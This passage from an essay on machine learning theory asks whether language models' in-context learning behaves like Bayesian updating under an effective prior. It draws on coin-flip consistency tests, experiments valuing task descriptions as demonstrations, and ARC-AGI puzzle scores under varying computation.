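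Tests on data other than text provide some evidence of a broad prior. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained on text, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size and speech recordings to 21.0%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 61.7% and 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model, which would far exceed the savings on the one gigabyte of test data. That matters little for a question about priors, which depends on how well the trained model predicts unfamiliar data. Models with up to 20 million parameters didn't transfer in this way to kinds of data missing from their training. However, images and sound contain a lot of local repetition, as text does, so the result doesn't show that Chinchilla could learn every short program.

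No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a simple proof using a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each new symbol is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program that runs the predictor can generate this sequence, but the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. For a language model, that program would have to include the model's billions of weights. The proof therefore rules out a fully universal prior for any real model, but not a prior that covers every task that has a short program.

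Sterkenburg's other criticism is more damaging to the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff's learner. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its running time that make the predictor count as an approximation. The claim becomes testable only when researchers fix the machine before they see the model's results, as Ozelim and Zenil did with F. Even then, a failed test counts only against that machine's prior, so a defender of the general claim can always propose another machine.

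## When models do not update as Bayesian learners would

An experimenter can infer a prior from a learning curve only if the model updates on evidence according to Bayes' rule. Comparing the model with one Bayesian learner can't settle this, because a poor match might only mean that the model has a different prior. A better test is to check for a property that Bayesian learners share whatever their priors.

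### A consistency test for any prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used exchangeable data, which is data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian learner that treats the flips as exchangeable gives the same probability of heads to the next flip and to the tenth flip from now, because it has the same information about both. This is the martingale property.

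A Bayesian learner's predictions also stay the same on average if it first generates imaginary flips from those predictions. Suppose a learner gives equal probability to a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time, so its probability of heads is 0.5. If it generates a flip that lands heads, its probability of heads on the next flip rises to 0.68, and if it generates tails, that probability falls to 0.32. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. If the average drifts, the learner's predictions are changing without new evidence.

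Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 simulated coin flips, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of one outcome, and had them generate 25 or 100 more. They compared the drift in these continuations with that of a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior. The models included Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When generating 25 flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian learner's 95% range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When generating 100, models left the range more often.

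The models did worse on other data. After 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly, and GPT-3.5 did so in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both drifted after 80 invented patient records, each listing a symptom and a disease.

Falck and colleagues also checked how quickly the models' uncertainty fell. For a fair coin, the spread of a Bayesian learner's estimates roughly halves each time the number of flips quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came close to the Bayesian rate.

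Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. This has weaker implications for few-shot learning curves, because the experimenter supplies the right answers in the prompt, so the model's errors don't affect its later predictions. When a model continues from its own output, small errors accumulate. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones.

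The test also assumes that the learner believes order is irrelevant. Order matters in most text, so a Bayesian learner trained on text might suspect the coin could change partway through. It would then fail the test even though it followed Bayes' rule. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the model having a prior over fixed tasks, which is what an effective prior is supposed to be, than against it following Bayes' rule.

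### Coin flips and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the updates directly in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Before seeing any flips, every model they tested favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Three example flips brought predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, but even 100 flips left a gap. In a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no clear difference.

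They then changed the coin partway through a run of 100 flips. It landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the rest. To describe how the models followed the change, Gupta and colleagues fitted a learner that keeps running counts of heads and tails and shrinks both before adding each new flip:

new count = γ × old count + (1 if the flip matches, otherwise 0)

When γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma model to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model. In the long run, the two counts sum to at most 1/(1 − γ), so the Mistral model's predictions were based on the equivalent of about 11 flips, and the Gemma model's on fewer than two. Instruction tuning lowered γ from 0.88 to 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it in Mistral-7B.

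Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' departures from the ideal to poor priors rather than faulty updates. That is hard to reconcile with the lowest values of γ, since a learner that remembers only two flips can't learn much about a fixed coin. But forgetting is sensible when a coin changes, as it did in this test, so the models might forget less when the evidence is consistent.

Forgetting can distort an estimate of prior weight in either direction. Suppose a task starts 12 bits behind its rivals and each demonstration supplies 3 bits, so that an ideal learner reaches even odds after four demonstrations. A forgetful learner keeps only 80% of its accumulated evidence at each step, so it can never hold more than 15 bits. There are two possibilities:

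- If its prior doesn't fade, it reaches even odds after eight demonstrations. An experimenter who assumed ideal updating would conclude that the task had started 24 bits behind. A task that really started 16 bits behind would never catch up.
- If its prior fades along with the evidence, as in the formula of Gupta and colleagues, it reaches even odds after three demonstrations, and the experimenter would conclude that the task had started only 9 bits behind.

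The efficiency coefficient K in Arora and colleagues' formula can't correct for this, because it scales the evidence from every demonstration equally.

### How many demonstrations a description is worth

These coin experiments leave some doubt about which prior the model started with. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) reduces this doubt by stating a prior in the prompt. The paper treats a written description of a task as a prior over tasks and measures how many demonstrations it is worth. If a description and five demonstrations lead to the same error as 15 demonstrations alone, the description has what the paper calls an effective sample size of ten.

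They first worked out what a description should be worth to an ideal learner. In their main example, the input is five numbers, and the answer is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The description supplies a guess at the five weights, each accurate to within a standard deviation of τ, and its precision is c = 1/τ². If the learner knows almost nothing else about the weights, the expected squared errors are

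- with the description alone: 5 ÷ c
- with t demonstrations alone: 5 ÷ (t − 6)

These are equal when t = c + 6. A description with τ = 0.1 has a precision of 100, so it is worth about 106 demonstrations.

A small chance that the description is about the wrong task removes most of this value. If the chance is 10%, even a perfectly precise description is worth only about 4.7 demonstrations at first, because the learner can't yet tell whether it applies. Demonstrations can confirm that it does, and after 100 of them the description with τ = 0.1 is worth another 83.5. A vague but reliable description that is also worth 4.7 demonstrations at first is worth only 0.45 after 100. So even for an ideal learner, an instruction doesn't replace a fixed number of demonstrations.

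Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on these problems, and the networks came close to the ideal. Reliable descriptions with a precision of 10 were worth 14.3 demonstrations to the networks and 16.1 to an ideal learner on the same prompts. In the other five-weight settings with complete descriptions, the two values were within 0.3 of each other before any demonstrations. Even the largest gap reflects a small difference in accuracy, since the descriptions removed 98.6% of the networks' initial error and 99.0% of the ideal learner's.

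The networks' mistakes also looked Bayesian. Some networks had trained only on relevant descriptions. When 10% of the test descriptions were irrelevant, these networks did worse with descriptions than without them from the sixth demonstration onwards, the same point at which a Bayesian learner certain that every description was relevant would have started doing worse. Inferring a prior from behaviour therefore works well for networks trained on the task.

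### Language models with and without reasoning

Pretrained language models are a harder case because nobody trained them specifically on these problems. Nguyen and colleagues gave them a simpler one. A prompt listed some numbers scattered around a hidden mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next number. The description said that the mean itself came from a normal distribution with, for example, a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10. Such a description is as informative as 60² ÷ 10² = 36 numbers, so its precision is 36. With n numbers in the prompt, the ideal prediction is

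(c × stated mean + n × average of the numbers) ÷ (c + n).

If c is 36, the stated mean is 510 and four numbers average 550, the ideal prediction is 514.

The researchers tested six models on 200 problems. They measured the value of each description in prompts with one, two and four numbers, and took the median:

| Predictor | Precision 4, no reasoning | Precision 4, reasoning | Precision 36, no reasoning | Precision 36, reasoning |
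|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 34* |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 24* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 3.3 | – | 28 |
| Ideal learner | 3.5 | 3.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

*Measured against the ideal learner's errors without a description, because the model's own errors without one never fell low enough for a comparison.

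If an experimenter assumed Bayesian updating and saw only the answers Opus 4.6 gave with reasoning off, they would conclude that it had started with information equivalent to about six numbers. The prompt had given it information equivalent to 36. With reasoning on, the same inference gives almost exactly 36. The two runs differed only in the reasoning setting.

As a check, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate stated means but described them as less precise, with a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. The ideal value fell to 13.7, and the values for Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14. These models were evidently using the stated precision as well as the stated mean.

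Reasoning also helped models detect when a description was wrong. In one test, the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong, in which case the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. In this test, the description was worth 5.0 numbers to an ideal learner and 0.3 to one that always trusted it 90%. With reasoning, it was worth 4.8 to GPT-6 Sol, 5.0 to Opus 4.6 and 3.2 to Haiku 5.5. Without reasoning, it was worth about 1 to GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6.

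But this success depended on the prompt stating the alternative. In another version, the prompt gave a 50% chance that the description was wrong and stated only that the mean would then be unknown. Nguyen and colleagues measured how strongly the models' trust in the description followed the evidence, with 1 as the ideal. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.96 when the prompt stated the alternative and 0.01 when it didn't, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.99 and 0.30. A Bayesian learner would have used its own prior over the alternatives and updated anyway. An ordinary few-shot prompt doesn't list the rival tasks, so it resembles the version in which the models did badly.

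Reasoning did not always lead to the ideal answer. gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its replies when the prompt included a description. Haiku 5.5 nearly always came close to the ideal answer when the prompt called the stated mean an earlier estimate with a standard error. When the prompt used a "±" sign instead, it often repeated the stated mean, even after reasoning. The problem has a textbook formula that a model can write out and apply. The results show that models can follow Bayes' rule explicitly when they recognise that it applies, but reveal little about how they weigh tasks that nobody has described.

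### More computation on the same puzzles

Discovering an unknown rule can take far more computation than combining a stated mean with a few numbers. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of puzzles that require such discoveries. A puzzle typically has two to five demonstrations, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. For each puzzle in the test sets, at least two people found the solution.

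In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC Prize's puzzles at its medium setting, and Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Each puzzle still came with only a few demonstrations, so the evidence per puzzle hadn't grown, and spending hadn't either. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reports that o3 scored 6.5% at its high setting for $0.83 per puzzle. Astra's runs cost $0.50.

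If an output grid in one of these puzzles has 100 cells and ten possible colours, a rule that predicts the grid exactly gains 332 bits over random colouring. Three such demonstrations supply about 1,000 bits, which is enough for a universal learner with unlimited computation to identify a rule with a description of several hundred bits. The claim that a few demonstrations supply far fewer bits than the task's description length may therefore be false for these puzzles.

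Finding the rule takes the most computation. A computer that tests a billion programs per second could try all of the about one trillion 40-bit programs in 18 minutes, but it would need 36 years to try every 60-bit program. Even so, entries in a 2020 contest on the original ARC puzzles together solved 49% of the private test set, mostly by brute-force program search. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist this method.

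Language models make such a search much shorter by proposing plausible programs first. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a system from the startup Poetiq in which GPT-5.2 writes code for each puzzle. The system runs the code, checks it and fixes errors. It scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for under $8 per puzzle.

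Checking candidate programs against the demonstrations can make up for a low prior weight on the right one. Suppose a model proposes the right program once in 1,000 tries. It has a 0.6% chance of finding the program in six tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. An experimenter who saw only the final answers would infer a much higher prior weight from the model's performance with 1,024 tries. Testing N tries can compensate for about log₂ N bits of prior weight, or ten bits for 1,024 tries.

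Isolating the effect of computation requires holding the model fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that an early version of o3 scored 76% on the original ARC puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 88% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much computation. The demonstrations were the same in both tests.

Astra may have outscored o3 because its training improved its reasoning, raised the prior weight of rules about coloured grids, or both. ARC-AGI-2 includes a public set of puzzles that developers can use for training. Low scores in 2025 were therefore poor evidence that the rules would always have a low prior weight in language models, and high scores in 2026 don't show that a model finds the rules immediately.

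### Prior weight at a stated amount of computation

A single learning curve can't give the exact prior weight of a task, because the formula for that weight, posterior × 2^(−R), requires a learner that weighs evidence correctly. Most of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested didn't do this without reasoning.

A weaker version of the argument makes no assumption about how the model updates. The model's predictions assign a joint probability to a list of correct answers whether it applies Bayes' rule, uses only recent demonstrations or looks up similar examples. If that probability is far higher than the one a universal program prior assigns to the same list, the model is more biased towards those answers than that prior is.

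This conclusion applies to a list of answers rather than to a task. The joint probability that a forgetful model assigns to a list depends on the order of the demonstrations, and its success on one list is weaker evidence of how it would do on another.

Comparisons between tasks are also fairly reliable if the tasks need similar computation. Swapping two labels takes almost no extra computation, so slower learning of reversed labels is still good evidence that models favour the ordinary ones. Translating Kalamang gives weaker evidence, because extra training helped a model translate better from the same material.

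Slow learning is good evidence of low prior weight only if extra computation doesn't speed it up. An experimenter can check this by measuring the learning curve at several reasoning settings. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's gains usually level off as its reasoning time increases, so a few settings may be enough.

The effective prior should be defined at a fixed amount of computation, because a single prior may not describe the same model at different settings. Opus 4.6 behaved as if one description were worth six numbers at one setting and 35 at another. With unlimited computation, a model that can run code could test every program in order of length, and its effective prior would then reflect its chosen search method rather than which tasks training had made likely. An effective prior measured without reasoning is more informative about what training made likely,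 while one measured with reasoning describes what the whole system can learn.

Solomonoff's learner has a universal prior that includes every program, however long it takes to run. A language model that answers immediately can use only rules it can find and carry out in one pass. Some of the model's apparent preference for familiar tasks may therefore be a preference for tasks that are quick to compute. Comparing the model with a universal learner that has a similar limit on running time would help distinguish the two preferences.
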